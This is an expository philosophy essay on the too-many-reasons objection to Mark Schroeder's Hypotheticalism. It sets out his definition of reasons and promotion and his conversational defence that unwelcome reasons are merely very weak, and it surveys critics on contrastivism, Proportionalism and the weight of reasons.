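# The too-many-reasons objection to Schroeder's Hypotheticalism

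## Schroeder's theory and the objection to it

Hypotheticalism is a theory about where reasons for action come from. Mark Schroeder developed it in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) as a version of an older view, the Humean Theory of Reasons, which holds that when a person has a reason, some desire of that person always explains why they have it. The older view is named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, although Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, thinks there is an excellent case that Hume never held it. Critics have long raised the too-many-reasons objection to the Humean theory. Some of people's desires are vile or silly, and it is hard to believe that every desire brings with it a reason to act. Schroeder grants that the unwelcome reasons exist but says they weigh next to nothing.

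### Ronnie and Bradley

Schroeder's argument starts with an example in which Ronnie and Bradley are both invited to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley cannot stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away.

"Reason" here means a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of someone's doing something, whether or not that person knows it. A motivating reason is a consideration that actually moves someone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but it is not a normative reason, because she is faithful. A normative reason can also fail to motivate. If nobody has told Ronnie about the dancing, it still counts in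 favour of his going, even though he cannot act on it. Schroeder (2010), in *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy*, makes clear that Hypotheticalism is directly an account of normative reasons only. The dispute is therefore over whether anything counts in favour of a person's acting on a horrible desire. Nobody doubts that she may feel drawn to act on it.

Normative reasons can also conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. What a person ought to do depends on how such reasons compare, and a reason's weight is how much it counts in the comparison. Schroeder's defence depends on distinguishing whether a reason exists from how much weight it has.

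The story mentions only one difference between Ronnie and Bradley, which is what they like. Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, infers that this difference, or some other psychological difference that goes along with it, explains why their reasons differ. Few philosophers would dispute this much. The Humean Theory generalises the claim, holding that whatever kind of psychological state explains Ronnie's reason also explains every other reason anyone has, and in the same way.

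That is a bold step, because many reasons do not look like Ronnie's. If Katie needs help, her need seems to be a reason for anybody to help her, whatever they want. Schroeder defends starting with Ronnie on methodological grounds. Suppose someone wants to find out what makes one person the ancestor of another, and begins by studying Eve, from whom (let us say) everyone descends. Any trait that all humans share could then seem to be what makes them her descendants, and there is nobody outside the group to rule it out. It would be better to study someone from whom only some people descend. Similarly, a reason that everybody shares offers no contrast case, whereas Ronnie's reason is one that Bradley lacks. This is a sensible argument about where to look first, but it cannot guarantee that what one finds there holds for all reasons, and Schroeder himself describes it as highly defeasible.

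An opponent of the Humean Theory can also accept that Ronnie's liking for dancing matters, but say that it matters only because everybody has a more basic reason to do what they enjoy. A Humean then has to say where that more basic reason comes from. If it comes from a desire, the account presupposes what it was meant to explain. If it does not, no desire explains at least one reason, and the theory is false. Schroeder avoids this dilemma by denying that Ronnie's reason depends on any further reason. He proposes that having a reason just consists in having the right sort of psychology.

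### The definition of a reason

The proposal needs an exact statement, and Tristram McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, picks out the definition that lies at the heart of the theory. A fact R is a reason for a person X to do an action A when, for some p, two things hold:

- p is the object of one of X's desires; and
- R's being true helps to explain why A, done by X, promotes p.

The letter p stands for a proposition or state of affairs. Sharadin (2014) remarks in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)* that it makes no sense to speak of promoting ice cream, so the object of a desire for ice cream has to be something like *that I have a cone of ice cream*.

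In Ronnie's case, X is Ronnie, A is going to the party, and p is *that Ronnie dances*. Ronnie wants to dance, which satisfies the first clause. The second clause is satisfied because going to the party promotes his dancing, since he is more likely to dance there than at home, and the fact that there will be dancing at the party helps explain why. That fact is R, his reason to go. The colour of the host's front door doesn't help explain why going would promote his dancing, so this desire doesn't make it a reason for him to go. For Bradley, A is staying at home and p is *that Bradley keeps away from dancing*. The same R helps explain why staying at home promotes p.

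The definition requires little. X need not know about R or want p very much, and p need not be worth wanting.

Ronnie's desire is not part of R either. *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (Schroeder 2007), an article that runs parallel to the book, treats the desire as a background condition, which must hold for a fact to be a reason but is not part of the reason. Similarly, a person has to satisfy certain conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions are not parts of the president. Many philosophers, Humeans among them, would include the desire in R. On their view, Ronnie's reason is, strictly speaking, that there will be dancing *and that he likes to dance*.

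Schroeder has two main arguments for treating desires this way. The first is that it lets ordinary talk be literally true. People say that the same fact is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. If each man's tastes were part of his reason, they would have different reasons, and no reason could ever belong to more than one person. The second argument is based on good deliberation. Joe wants coffee, thinks "there is coffee at the Mill", and sets off. He has reasoned well without thinking about his desires, and if the things people think about when they deliberate well are their reasons, his desire is not one of them.

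The reviewer of *Slaves of the Passions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disputes both arguments. The reviewer finds it just as natural to say that Ronnie's reason is that he likes dancing. The reviewer also finds it hard to see that Joe would be reasoning badly if he reminded himself that he likes coffee, though he would be wasting time. Someone else working out where Joe should go would naturally mention his taste for coffee, so perhaps Joe leaves it out only because it is obvious. The reply about Joe seems more damaging, since Schroeder needs including the desire to be a mistake, not just a waste of effort.

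Whether a desire is part of a reason or a condition on it does not affect how many things people have reason to do. Ronnie has a reason to go either way. The two views differ about the content of that reason, which on Schroeder's view is usually a plain fact about the world. The same is true for people with very strange desires.

### Promotion and the three routes home

The remaining term in the definition is "promotes". Schroeder defines it by comparing probabilities. An action promotes p when p is more likely given the action than it would be if the agent did nothing:

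pr(p | X does A) > pr(p | X does nothing)

Any increase, however small, is enough. Schroeder argues for this very relaxed standard with an example about driving home from work. The driver wants to be home by six and can choose among three routes.

| Route | Chance of being home by six | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | 100% | ugly |
| Compromise | 50% | pleasant |
| Scenic | 0% | equally pleasant |

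Stricter accounts of promotion fail here. One, which Schroeder traces to Kant's discussion of what a person *must* do to reach an end, says that an action promotes a desire only if it is necessary for satisfying that desire. Neither Timely nor Compromise is necessary, because the other is available. The driver would then have a reason to take one or the other, but no reason to take Timely and no reason to take Compromise, which is absurd. A still stricter account, on which a desire gives a reason only for the action desired, fails even for Ronnie, whose desire to dance gives him a reason to go to a party.

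The driver clearly has a reason to take Timely. It is less obvious that she has a reason to take Compromise, since Timely is better for getting home by six. But suppose she also enjoys pleasant surroundings. If she enjoys them enough, she ought to take Compromise. She never ought to take Scenic, because it is no prettier than Compromise and has no chance of getting her home by six. So Compromise has something in its favour that Scenic lacks, whether or not she cares about the view. This is a reason to take Compromise, and it comes from her desire to be home by six.

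As the chance that Compromise gets her home in time falls to a third, then a quarter, then 1%, the route's advantage over Scenic shrinks but does not disappear. So even at 1%, there is some reason to take Compromise.

Suppose being home by six counts for 10 and pleasant surroundings count for *s*. Timely then scores 10, Compromise scores 5 + *s*, and Scenic scores *s*, so Compromise beats Timely if *s* is greater than 5. If Compromise's chance of getting you home by six drops to 1%, it scores 0.1 + *s* and is the best route only if *s* is greater than 9.9. But it still beats Scenic by 0.1, whatever the value of *s*.

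The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer points out a limit to this argument. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of winning a lottery and could switch to an option with a 49% chance. By the reasoning about Compromise, she should have some reason to switch, since 49% is better than some third option at 10%. By the definition of promotion she has none, because switching lowers the chance she would have if she did nothing. The reviewer thinks the definition is right here and complains that Schroeder treats the two cases differently. The difference doesn't show in the driver's case, because a driver who does nothing stays at work and has no chance of being home by six, so any chance at all is an improvement.

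Other critics object to the baseline of doing nothing. Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, describe Julie, who can press a button that will certainly give her what she wants. Unknown to her, a man called Black will bring about the same result if she does not press it. Pressing the button does not raise the probability, which is 1 either way, so by Schroeder's definition it does not promote her desire. Behrends and DiPaolo find that implausible. In a second case, Austin will get what he wants only if he keeps still. He plainly has a reason to do nothing, but doing nothing cannot raise the probability above the baseline, which is also doing nothing.

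Fischer (2017), in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, defends Schroeder against the first kind of case. Fischer argues that a Humean should care whether an action makes a difference to the satisfaction of a desire, and Julie's pressing the button affects only how she gets what she wants, since she will get it regardless. This is a reasonable thing for a Humean to say about Julie, but it helps less with Austin, whose keeping still makes all the difference to whether his desire is satisfied. Both cases concern reasons that the definition seems to leave out. Amending it to include them would give the theory more reasons than before, so the dispute does not help answer the charge that it already has too many.

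### Proportionalism

The invented scores for the three routes were calculated by multiplying how much the driver wants something by how likely a route is to secure it. That calculation assumes Proportionalism, the view that a reason's weight varies with the strength of the desire behind it and with how well the action promotes that desire. Proportionalism fits the easy cases well. If Ronnie's desire to dance grows stronger, his reason to go to the party seems to grow stronger too. If there are plenty of other places to dance tonight, his reason to go to this party seems weaker.

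The definition of a reason does not require Proportionalism, though most writers have assumed that a Humean must accept it. According to Schroeder, the fact that Ronnie likes to dance explains his reason, and how much he likes it is irrelevant. The argument about the three routes does not need Proportionalism either, since the comparison with Scenic shows that there is a reason to take Compromise without relying on any formula for that reason's weight.

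### The objection

With the theory in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. If the Humean Theory is true, desires explain reasons: when a person wants something and an action would promote it, she has a reason to do that action.
2. Either the notion of a desire already presupposes the notion of a reason, or it does not.
3. If it does, desires cannot explain reasons, because the explanation would run in a circle.
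4. If it does not, nothing stops people from having desires that it is immoral or senseless to pursue, and by the first premise they have reasons to pursue them.
5. There are no such reasons.
6. So the Humean Theory is false.

Premise 3 rules out an obvious reply. A Humean might say that only some wants count as desires in the relevant sense, for instance those there is reason to have. This would exclude the problematic cases, but only by using the notion of a reason to say which desires give reasons. Schroeder cannot do that, because he uses "desire" as a placeholder for whatever psychological state explains Ronnie's reason, provided we can ultimately explain that state without normative terms.

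Schroeder could adopt a milder restriction and allow only informed desires to give reasons. In his reply to critics, he agrees that this would be an easy change, so long as the account of being informed contains no normative clause. He left desires unrestricted partly to show how much his response to the objection could handle. The restriction would not remove the worst examples, because a person can know everything relevant about an appalling project and still want to carry it out.

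Schroeder gives two examples for premise 4. In one, his Cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer. To become one, she has to stake out victims, sharpen her axe and practise her swing. Each of these actions makes her more likely to succeed than if she did nothing, so each promotes the object of her desire. Under the definition, any fact that helps explain why an action does this, such as the fact that a certain neighbour walks home alone at night, is a reason for Lucille to do it. Most people would say that there is no reason at all for her to do these things.

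Schroeder's Aunt Margaret wants to recreate on Mars a scene photographed on page 78 of the November 2001 Martha Stewart Living catalogue. Nobody will give her a spacecraft, so she would have to build one, presumably in her backyard. Building it would advance her project more than doing nothing, and the fact that no one else will get her furniture to Mars helps explain why. By the definition, that fact is therefore a reason for her to start building. This too sounds wrong, and morality can't explain why, since her project hurts nobody. A Humean who found a special way to disqualify wicked desires would still have to deal with her case.

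The problem also arises with ordinary desires. Most people want to be well nourished, and cars contain iron. If eating a car would make someone even slightly likelier to get enough iron, Hypotheticalism implies that they have a reason to eat it. This absurd result comes from Schroeder's relaxed standard for promotion, which he adopted partly to make room for reasons that everyone shares. Because the relaxed standard also produces more implausible reasons, Hypotheticalism is more exposed to the objection than stricter versions of the Humean Theory, as Schroeder acknowledges.

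The objection has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, given above, is that the Humean Theory implies that Lucille and Margaret have *some* reason to do what they want to do, when they have none. This form doesn't concern the weight of reasons and rests entirely on the intuition behind premise 5.

The stronger form of the objection adds Proportionalism. Suppose Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer more than anything else. Staking out victims is necessary for this, so her reason to do it comes from her strongest desire and should be among her weightiest. Her reasons against it must also come from her desires, perhaps a desire to stay out of prison, and we can suppose these are as weak as we like. Her victims' interest in staying alive bears on what she has reason to do only if sparing them would promote something she wants. If what a person ought to do depends on the balance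 of her reasons, Lucille ought, all things considered, to stake out her victims. Similarly, if Margaret cares about her photograph above all else, she ought to start on the spacecraft.

These conclusions are much harder to accept than the claim that the two women have some reason or other. A philosopher who is unsure whether Margaret has any reason to build a spacecraft can still deny that she ought to build one. The stronger form of the objection is therefore more damaging to anyone who accepts both the Humean Theory and Proportionalism, but it refutes only the combination. Schroeder rejects Proportionalism, so he can deny that Lucille ought to stake out anybody. He must still say that she has a reason to, and he defends this by arguing that people would have the intuition that there is no reason even if there were a sufficiently slight one.

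## Why a true claim about a reason can sound false

A Humean can answer the objection by restricting which desires give reasons, or by accepting the unwelcome reasons and explaining why people are so sure they do not exist. Schroeder takes the second approach, and two of his critics, Russ Shafer-Landau and McPherson, think he accepts too much. They worry about uninformed desires, though according to Schroeder neither disputes the steps of his explanation. Suppose a woman wants to drink what is in her glass because she thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Lifting the glass promotes what she wants, so on the unrestricted theory she has a reason to lift it. If only desires that people would keep when fully informed gave reasons, this one would give her none.

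Schroeder could add that restriction, but Lucille's and Margaret's desires might satisfy it. It also would not remove the reason to eat a car, since most people would still want to be well nourished however much they learned. So even a restricted theory needs to explain why the reasons it implies can seem not to exist.

### The argument from conversation

Schroeder's explanation concerns sentences such as "There is a reason for Margaret to start building her spacecraft". Someone who says this does not say what the reason is or how weighty it is. Schroeder argues that each omission leads hearers to assume that the reason is weighty.

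People usually talk about reasons because they are trying to decide something, so the weightiest reasons interest them most. Schroeder imagines a list, made by God, of all the pros and cons of an action. The list might be infinitely long, with only the top worth anyone's attention. So when a speaker mentions a reason without stating its weight, hearers assume it is one from near the top.

Leaving the reason unnamed strengthens this assumption. Schroeder relies on the philosopher of language Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. Because hearers expect speakers to follow the maxim, a speaker can convey more than her words literally mean. Weak reasons are far more common than weighty ones, so hearers would learn almost nothing from being told only that an action has some weak reason in its favour. A speaker with only a weak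 reason in mind should therefore at least say what it is. If she doesn't, her hearers conclude that she has a weighty one in mind.

If this is right, a true claim about a very weak reason will sound false. It should sound better if the speaker names the reason, because the claim is then no longer uninformative. It should sound better still if the speaker adds that the reason is a very poor one, because this cancels any remaining suggestion that the reason is weighty.

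Schroeder illustrates this with the claim "You have a reason to eat your car", which sounds obviously false. He then gives the reason, which is that the car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron. The claim still sounds mad, but slightly less so, and Schroeder remarks that if anything is a reason to eat a car, surely this is. He then adds that the reason is about as poor as reasons can get, and that it would be irrational even to consider eating the car. With this added, he thinks the claim sounds at least somewhat more reasonable.

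He says the same about Margaret. It is very odd to say that there is a reason for her to start on her spacecraft. It is less odd to say that one reason is that nobody else will help get her furniture to Mars, and less odd still if the speaker makes clear that this is an extremely weak reason.

Schroeder's article does not apply these steps to Lucille's case, which looks harder. Someone might say that Lucille has a reason to watch a certain house, then that the reason is that its owner walks home alone at night, and then that this reason is negligible. Naming the reason makes the claim sound more sinister, if anything. Even the last claim may sound wrong, because many people think that a victim's being easy to ambush should count for nothing with her. Disgust at the subject may hide the improvement that Schroeder predicts, but if so, the argument from conversation explains only part of the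 resistance to her reason.

### Does sounding better show that the claim was true?

A claim can become less objectionable without being true. Suppose a stranger insists you owe him a thousand pounds, then says he meant a penny. The second claim is much less objectionable, but you may still owe him nothing. Similarly, someone who thinks the iron is no reason at all to eat a car will find "an extremely weak reason" less objectionable than "a reason", because it is closer to what she believes. She can also agree that the iron would be a reason if anything were. So the way the car example unfolds fits her view as well as Schroeder's.

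Schroeder argues that people would have the intuition that there is no reason even if there were a very slight one. If so, the intuition can't show whether there is a slight reason or none, and premise 5 of the objection loses most of its support. Schroeder therefore doesn't need the example to prove that the reason exists, but the case for very weak reasons has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the argument about the three routes home. The defence also works only if the reasons really are weak. If Lucille's reason were as strong as her desire, hearers who took it to be weighty would be right.

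There is independent evidence that talk of a reason can suggest more than it literally means. Fogal and Sylvan's *Contextualism about Epistemic Reasons* discusses reasons for belief, such as an animal's stripes, which are a reason to believe that it is a zebra. A speaker can cite the stripes and then add, without contradicting herself, that they are hardly decisive because the animal might be a disguised mule. Speakers can usually withdraw conversational suggestions in this way, and Schroeder needs this to be true of the suggestion of weight.

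### The problem of denials

Negative reason existentials, which are statements that there is no reason to do something, are harder for Schroeder. For example, "There's no reason to cry over spilled milk" sounds true, yet almost anyone who has spilled some milk has a desire that crying would promote to some tiny extent, if only the desire to feel better. Justin Snedegar (2013) argues in *Negative Reason Existentials* that Schroeder's treatment of such statements is unsatisfactory. Fogal and Sylvan, who refer to Snedegar on this point, note that explaining why a true claim sounds false does not yet explain why its false denial sounds true.

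Explaining why a true claim is misleading is a separate task from explaining why people accept its denial. If a student passed all her exams, saying that she passed some of them is misleading because it suggests that she failed others, but nobody would accept that she passed none. By contrast, people readily say that there is no reason to cry over spilled milk.

Fogal and Sylvan mention two possible explanations for why it can sound right to deny that a fact is a reason, even when it is one. The denial might convey something true, for instance that there is no sufficiently good reason. Or the speaker might be using "not" to reject a way of talking, as in "She's not happy, she's ecstatic", and mean that nobody should treat the fact as a reason in this conversation.

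Fogal, in *Reasons, Reason, and Context*, gives Schroeder more support with everyday parallels. People say "There's no water left" when a couple of drops remain, and an angry person can say "I'm not angry" if the anger is too slight to matter in the context. Context also strengthens positive claims. "There is water on the floor" is literally true of a single drop, but saying so would normally be pointless unless there were a good deal more. Fogal thinks "There is reason to do it" works the same way, and hears nothing wrong with adding "but not very much".

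How much is enough depends on the conversation. In an example from Fogal and Sylvan, Lena has seen John's coat and hat hanging outside his office door. It is fine to say over a drink in a tavern that she has a reason to think he was at work, but it may not be fine to say so to a detective trying to establish whether he was at the scene of a crime.

"There's no water left" is arguably true when some water remains, because in that context "no water" means no usable amount. Schroeder could agree. If "no reason" similarly means no reason worth counting, people speak truly when they say there is no reason to eat a car, and Hypotheticalism does not contradict them. The too-many-reasons objection needs people to have the intuition that there is not even the slightest reason to do so. Fogal's parallels make it doubtful that ordinary remarks about reasons are that exact.

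### Reasons for one thing rather than another

In *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, Snedegar explains the denials differently. He defends contrastivism about reasons, on which a fact is a reason for one thing rather than another, never a reason to do something full stop. A friend's birthday, for example, is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than no cake, but not rather than a lemon one. Speakers usually leave the alternatives out, and Snedegar thinks the context then supplies them.

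On this view, the saying about spilled milk can be literally true. Someone who says it is normally comparing crying with mopping up and getting on with the day, and nothing favours crying in that comparison. If the alternatives are instead crying and smashing the jug, the fact that crying breaks nothing is a reason to cry. The two claims don't conflict because they concern different alternatives, so there is no false denial to explain.

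To motivate the view, Snedegar imagines having to get to a campus twenty miles away without wearing himself out. The distance is a reason to drive rather than cycle, and also a reason to cycle rather than run. An opponent could say this just means the distance is a stronger reason to drive than to cycle, and a stronger reason to cycle than to run. Schroeder suggested this kind of analysis to Snedegar in conversation. Snedegar replies that "rather than" doesn't mean this elsewhere. "Bob went to the store rather than to the gym" means roughly that he went to the store and not to the gym. If "rather than" means "and not" here too, the distance is both a reason to cycle and a reason not to cycle, and a single desire, to avoid getting tired, explains both. Snedegar finds that implausible.

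In his argument about the drive home, Schroeder infers from Compromise's advantage over Scenic that there is a reason to take Compromise. A contrastivist can accept the advantage but infer only that there is a reason to take Compromise rather than Scenic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* gives the parallel case of a charity that gets money to where it should go only 20% of the time. The aim of relieving hunger gives someone a reason to donate to it rather than buy an expensive dinner, but no reason to donate to it rather than to a reliable charity.

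This does not help a Humean with the case of Lucille. The obvious alternative to staking out a victim is leaving him alone, and staking him out does more to promote her desire. If desires explain contrastive reasons, she has a reason to stake him out rather than leave him alone. Likewise, Margaret has a reason to build a spacecraft rather than not build one. Whether the car's iron is a reason to eat it depends on the alternative. The iron is no reason to eat the car rather than a plate of spinach, but it may be a reason to eat the car rather than nothing.

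A contrastivist has to say what determines the alternatives, and a popular answer is the question the speakers are trying to settle. She also has to explain how reasons relative to different alternatives fit together. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, points out that if a fact is a reason to jog rather than walk, and to walk rather than drive, it should also be a reason to jog rather than drive. Contrastivism alone does not guarantee this, so he appeals to an account of what it is to promote a goal.

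Snedegar observes that stress can bring different alternatives to mind. "You have a reason to buy some *milk*" suggests a contrast with buying juice, while "You have a reason to *buy* some milk" suggests a contrast with stealing it. A later response to Snedegar raises the possibility that the alternatives come from this emphasis rather than from the meaning of "reason". The saying about spilled milk would then be no evidence for contrastivism. The response also offers contrastivists another solution, which is compatible with Schroeder's argument from conversation.

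### Too many facts

Lucille, Margaret and the car-eater all have reasons to do things that nobody should do. In *Slaves of the Passions? On Schroeder's New Humeanism*, Alex Gregory (2011) objects that Hypotheticalism also produces too many reasons for sensible actions. Suppose Gregory wants to get to work comfortably, and it might rain. Every friend who might offer him a lift makes a comfortable journey more likely, so making friends promotes what he wants. The fact that friends can give him lifts is a believable reason to make some.

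However, the definition of a reason covers any fact that helps explain why making friends would promote his desire. One such fact is that the insides of cars tend to stay dry in the rain. Another is that the government maintains a road between his house and his workplace. Under the definition, each of these facts is a reason on its own for him to make friends. If facts about absences can also help explain things, the fact that cars do not generally contain mischievous rhinoceroses is another reason. In *A New Theory of Humean Reasons*, Bedke (2008) adds that laws of nature will often count as reasons, since they help explain why actions have the effects they do. The law of gravity would presumably be one of Lucille's reasons to practise her swing.

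Gregory thinks that low weight cannot explain these cases. Schroeder's explanation applies when people reject a reason because they overestimate its weight. According to Gregory, the dryness of cars lacks the kind of relevance to making friends that a reason of any weight would need. He adds that a normative reason should perhaps be enough on its own to make an action intelligible. If he cited only the upkeep of the road to explain why he had made friends, nobody would understand him.

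Schroeder's own test favours Gregory here. "One reason to make friends is that cars stay dry inside" already names the reason, and adding that it is an extremely weak one hardly makes the claim sound true. In his reply to critics, Schroeder defends an unwelcome reason provided that it is the kind of thing that would be a reason for the action if anything were. The iron in a car meets this condition as a reason to eat the car, because it is hard to think of a better one. But there are many better reasons to make friends than the fact that cars stay dry inside.

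A different conversational explanation might help Schroeder more. Fogal argues that when people cite a fact as a reason, they use it to stand for a group of facts that support the action only when taken together. Which fact they should cite depends partly on what their hearers already know. Everyone knows that cars keep the rain out, so there is usually no point in saying so, but it would be worth telling someone who had only ever seen open-topped cars, at least as a reason to accept a lift. Citing the fact would then sound odd because it is obvious, regardless of how weighty a reason it is.

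But this makes it harder to maintain that each fact is a reason in its own right. Fogal notes that it sounds wrong to say that someone like Ronnie has two reasons to go to the party, that there will be dancing and that he loves to dance. The speaker seems to have counted the same support twice, and Fogal knows of nothing she could add to fix this without changing the facts of the case. Listing lifts, dry interiors and a well-kept road as three reasons to make friends sounds wrong in the same way. Schroeder relies on a distinction between reasons and background conditions, but Fogal suspects that it reflects people's interests more than any difference in the world, like the distinction between the striking of a match and the oxygen that lets it burn.

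Schroeder could narrow his definition so that only some of the facts in an explanation count as reasons. Gregory thinks such a change might work but doubts that Schroeder can accept it, because he needs the permissive definition to explain how people with very different desires can share the same reasons.

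## What makes a reason weighty, if not the strength of a desire

Schroeder's reply works only if Margaret's reason to start on the spacecraft stays very light, however strongly she wants her Martian scene. He rejects Proportionalism, so he needs another account of what makes a reason weighty.

It is less clear how much of an account of weight Schroeder needs. In his article, he suggests that almost any reasonable view would do, as long as it correctly identifies which reasons are weighty. In the book, he accepts that he needs to say more. Shackel (2013), in *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons*, quotes him as granting that Hypotheticalism needs enough of an account to support the claim on which his reply depends.

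### The case against Proportionalism

According to Schroeder, most Humeans accept Proportionalism because they think they need it. They hope to explain reasons without normative terms, so they must explain the weight of reasons without them too, and strength of desire is the obvious candidate. Schroeder thinks it would be a poor explanation even if it picked out the right reasons as weighty. To call one of Ronnie's reasons weightier than another is to say that he ought to place more weight on it when he deliberates. "Ought" presumably means the same there as in "Ronnie ought to go to the party". An account of weight in terms of strong desires would therefore have to explain "ought" in both sentences, and Schroeder thinks it could not. He makes the same point about "good", which should mean the same in "a good reason" as in "a good knife".

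Schroeder also thinks that Proportionalism picks out the wrong reasons, and he uses Margaret as an example. Evers (*In Defence of Proportionalism*, 2014) doubts that the example is a good one. On Proportionalism, a reason's weight depends on how well the action promotes the desire as well as on how strong the desire is, and a spacecraft built in Margaret's backyard will almost certainly not reach Mars. If her desire has a strength of 1,000 and building the spacecraft gives her a one-in-a-million chance of satisfying it, her reason to build it has a weight of only 0.001.

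Lucille suits Schroeder's purpose better, because practising her swing may work very well. Evers offers a similar case, in which a psychopath strongly desires to torture some puppies and can easily do so with a poker. Evers admits that many people will deny that the psychopath has a strong reason to do this, but he thinks a Humean should maintain that the psychopath does. Humeans start from the thought that Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because he likes dancing. It is just as natural to think he has only a weak reason if he doesn't like dancing much, and Evers argues that a Humean who trusts one of these intuitions must trust the other. When people judge that there is strong reason for the psychopath to stop, they may mean that they themselves have reason to hope he stops.

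This position is consistent, but it does not answer the stronger form of the too-many-reasons objection. A Humean who follows Evers has to accept that the psychopath may have most reason to burn the puppies.

Schroeder also argues that Proportionalism cannot explain the truism that someone who deliberates correctly gives more weight to the weightier of two reasons. Evers replies that if "deliberating correctly" means deliberating in line with the weights reasons have, the truism holds trivially, whatever gives reasons those weights. But Schroeder wants "correct" to mean the same thing here as it does everywhere else, such as in "a correct move in chess", and his own theory of weight starts from that general notion.

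### Tom Grabit and his twin

Schroeder motivates the theory with a story about reasons for belief, which he borrows from the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson. A passer-by sees Tom Grabit come out of the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle. This is a good reason to believe that Tom stole the book. But suppose Tom has an identical twin, Tim. This is a reason to give the sighting less weight, though it isn't evidence that Tom is innocent, since thieves can have twins. The sighting is still a reason, because its weight would fall further if there were a third identical brother, Tam.

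If Mrs Grabit, the twins' mother, said this morning that Tim is in Bangkok all week, her remark is a reason to discount the fact that Tom has a twin, so the sighting recovers some of its weight. If she is a notorious liar, the sighting loses weight again. Schroeder concludes that a reason's weight depends on the reasons for placing more or less weight on it, whose own weight depends on further reasons. Eventually there are no more such reasons to consider, and the weight of the sighting is settled.

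### The circle and the two-part definition

Schroeder's general theory says that one set of reasons is weightier than another when it is correct to place more weight on it in deliberation. It is correct to do something when the right kind of reasons for doing it outweigh the right kind of reasons against. Placing weight on a reason is itself something people do, so this standard of correctness applies to it too. Set A is therefore weightier than set B when the right kind of reasons for placing more weight on A are weightier than the right kind of reasons for placing more weight on B, which means that the explanation of "weightier" uses the word itself.

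Schroeder tries to break the circle with a definition in two parts. Shackel reproduces the wording:

- *Weight Base*: one way for A to be weightier than B is "for set B to be empty, but A non-empty". In other words, some reasons always outweigh no reasons.
- *Weight Recursion*: the other way is for the set of right-kind reasons to place more weight on A to be weightier than the corresponding set for B.

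The Grabit story shows how this is supposed to work if we add that Tom has never stolen anything before and that the light outside the library was good.

| Comparison | In favour of the sighting | On the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Did Tom steal the book? | The passer-by saw him with it | Tom has never stolen before |
| Which of those deserves more weight? | The light was good | Tom has an identical twin |
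| Which of *those* deserves more weight? | Mrs Grabit says Tim is in Bangkok | Nothing |

The bottom row has a reason on one side and none on the other, so Weight Base applies. Weight Recursion then applies to the rows above, so the good light outweighs the existence of the twin, and the sighting therefore outweighs Tom's clean record.

The example needs the good light because Schroeder denies that Mrs Grabit's remark is itself a reason to place more weight on the sighting. Without the light, the middle row would have the twin on one side and nothing on the other. Under Weight Base, any reason outweighs none, however thoroughly discredited it is, so the twin would be the weightier reason even if he were certainly in Bangkok.

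Evers (2009) raises a related doubt in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*. The twin reduces the weight of the sighting without removing it, so we need to know how much weight such considerations take away, as well as that they run out. But weight is what the definition was supposed to explain. Schroeder could say that the sighting outweighs fewer rivals when there are three brothers than when there are two, but he would still have to show that this follows from the two clauses.

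### The right kind of reasons

Some reasons for placing weight on a consideration have no bearing on how weighty it is. If Tom paid the passer-by to ignore what she saw, she would have a reason to ignore it, but what she saw would be just as good evidence as before. Schroeder excludes such reasons by comparing deliberation with chess. Everyone who plays chess has a reason to follow the rules because they are playing. These shared reasons determine which moves are correct, so a bribe to move a rook diagonally doesn't make the move correct.

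The right kind of reasons for an activity are the ones that everyone engaged in it has because they are engaged in it. Schroeder takes placing weight on reasons to be the activity of deciding what to do, which every agent engages in. So the right kind of reasons for placing weight are agent-neutral reasons, which everyone has whatever they desire. Ryan cannot stand Katie, and this may give him many reasons to place little weight on her need for help. But those reasons don't make her need less weighty, because other people don't share them.

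Evers thinks this excludes too much. Suppose he is choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream and likes both. He had chocolate yesterday and enjoys variety, which seems an excellent reason to place more weight on his liking for vanilla, though many people don't share that reason. Schroeder might reply that the wish for variety is another reason to choose vanilla, not a reason about how to weigh the others. Evers doubts that anyone can neatly separate these two kinds of reason. For example, an unfinished article could be a reason not to go to the opera, or a reason to place less weight on the reasons for going.

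The comparison with chess also depends on how one describes the activity. Someone choosing an ice cream is deliberating, but he is also deliberating about ice cream, and the smaller group of people doing that may share reasons that deliberators in general do not. Schroeder needs to explain why only the broader description matters.

### Margaret's reason again

On this theory, Margaret's enthusiasm cannot make her reason weighty. It may give her a reason to take her project seriously, but it doesn't give anyone else one, so it is the wrong kind of reason to affect weight. Schroeder also needs something that makes her reason light.

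Suppose building the spacecraft would use up her savings, which she wants to keep. For her reason to keep them to outweigh her reason to build, there would have to be reasons that everyone shares for giving more weight to keeping them, and these would have to outweigh any shared reasons for giving more weight to building. If there are no shared reasons on either side, neither clause applies. Her reason to build would then be unranked against her reason to save, which is different from being light.

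In his article, Schroeder does not identify the shared reasons that would make Margaret's reason light. He relies on the idea that the correct view of weight, whatever it is, will match people's firm judgements about which reasons are weighty. David Sobel, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, rightly says that Schroeder has room to "assume" that such reasons are tiny. This assumption does not explain why Margaret's reason is light, but it is some defence, because the stronger form of the objection requires the weight of such reasons to match the strength of the desire.

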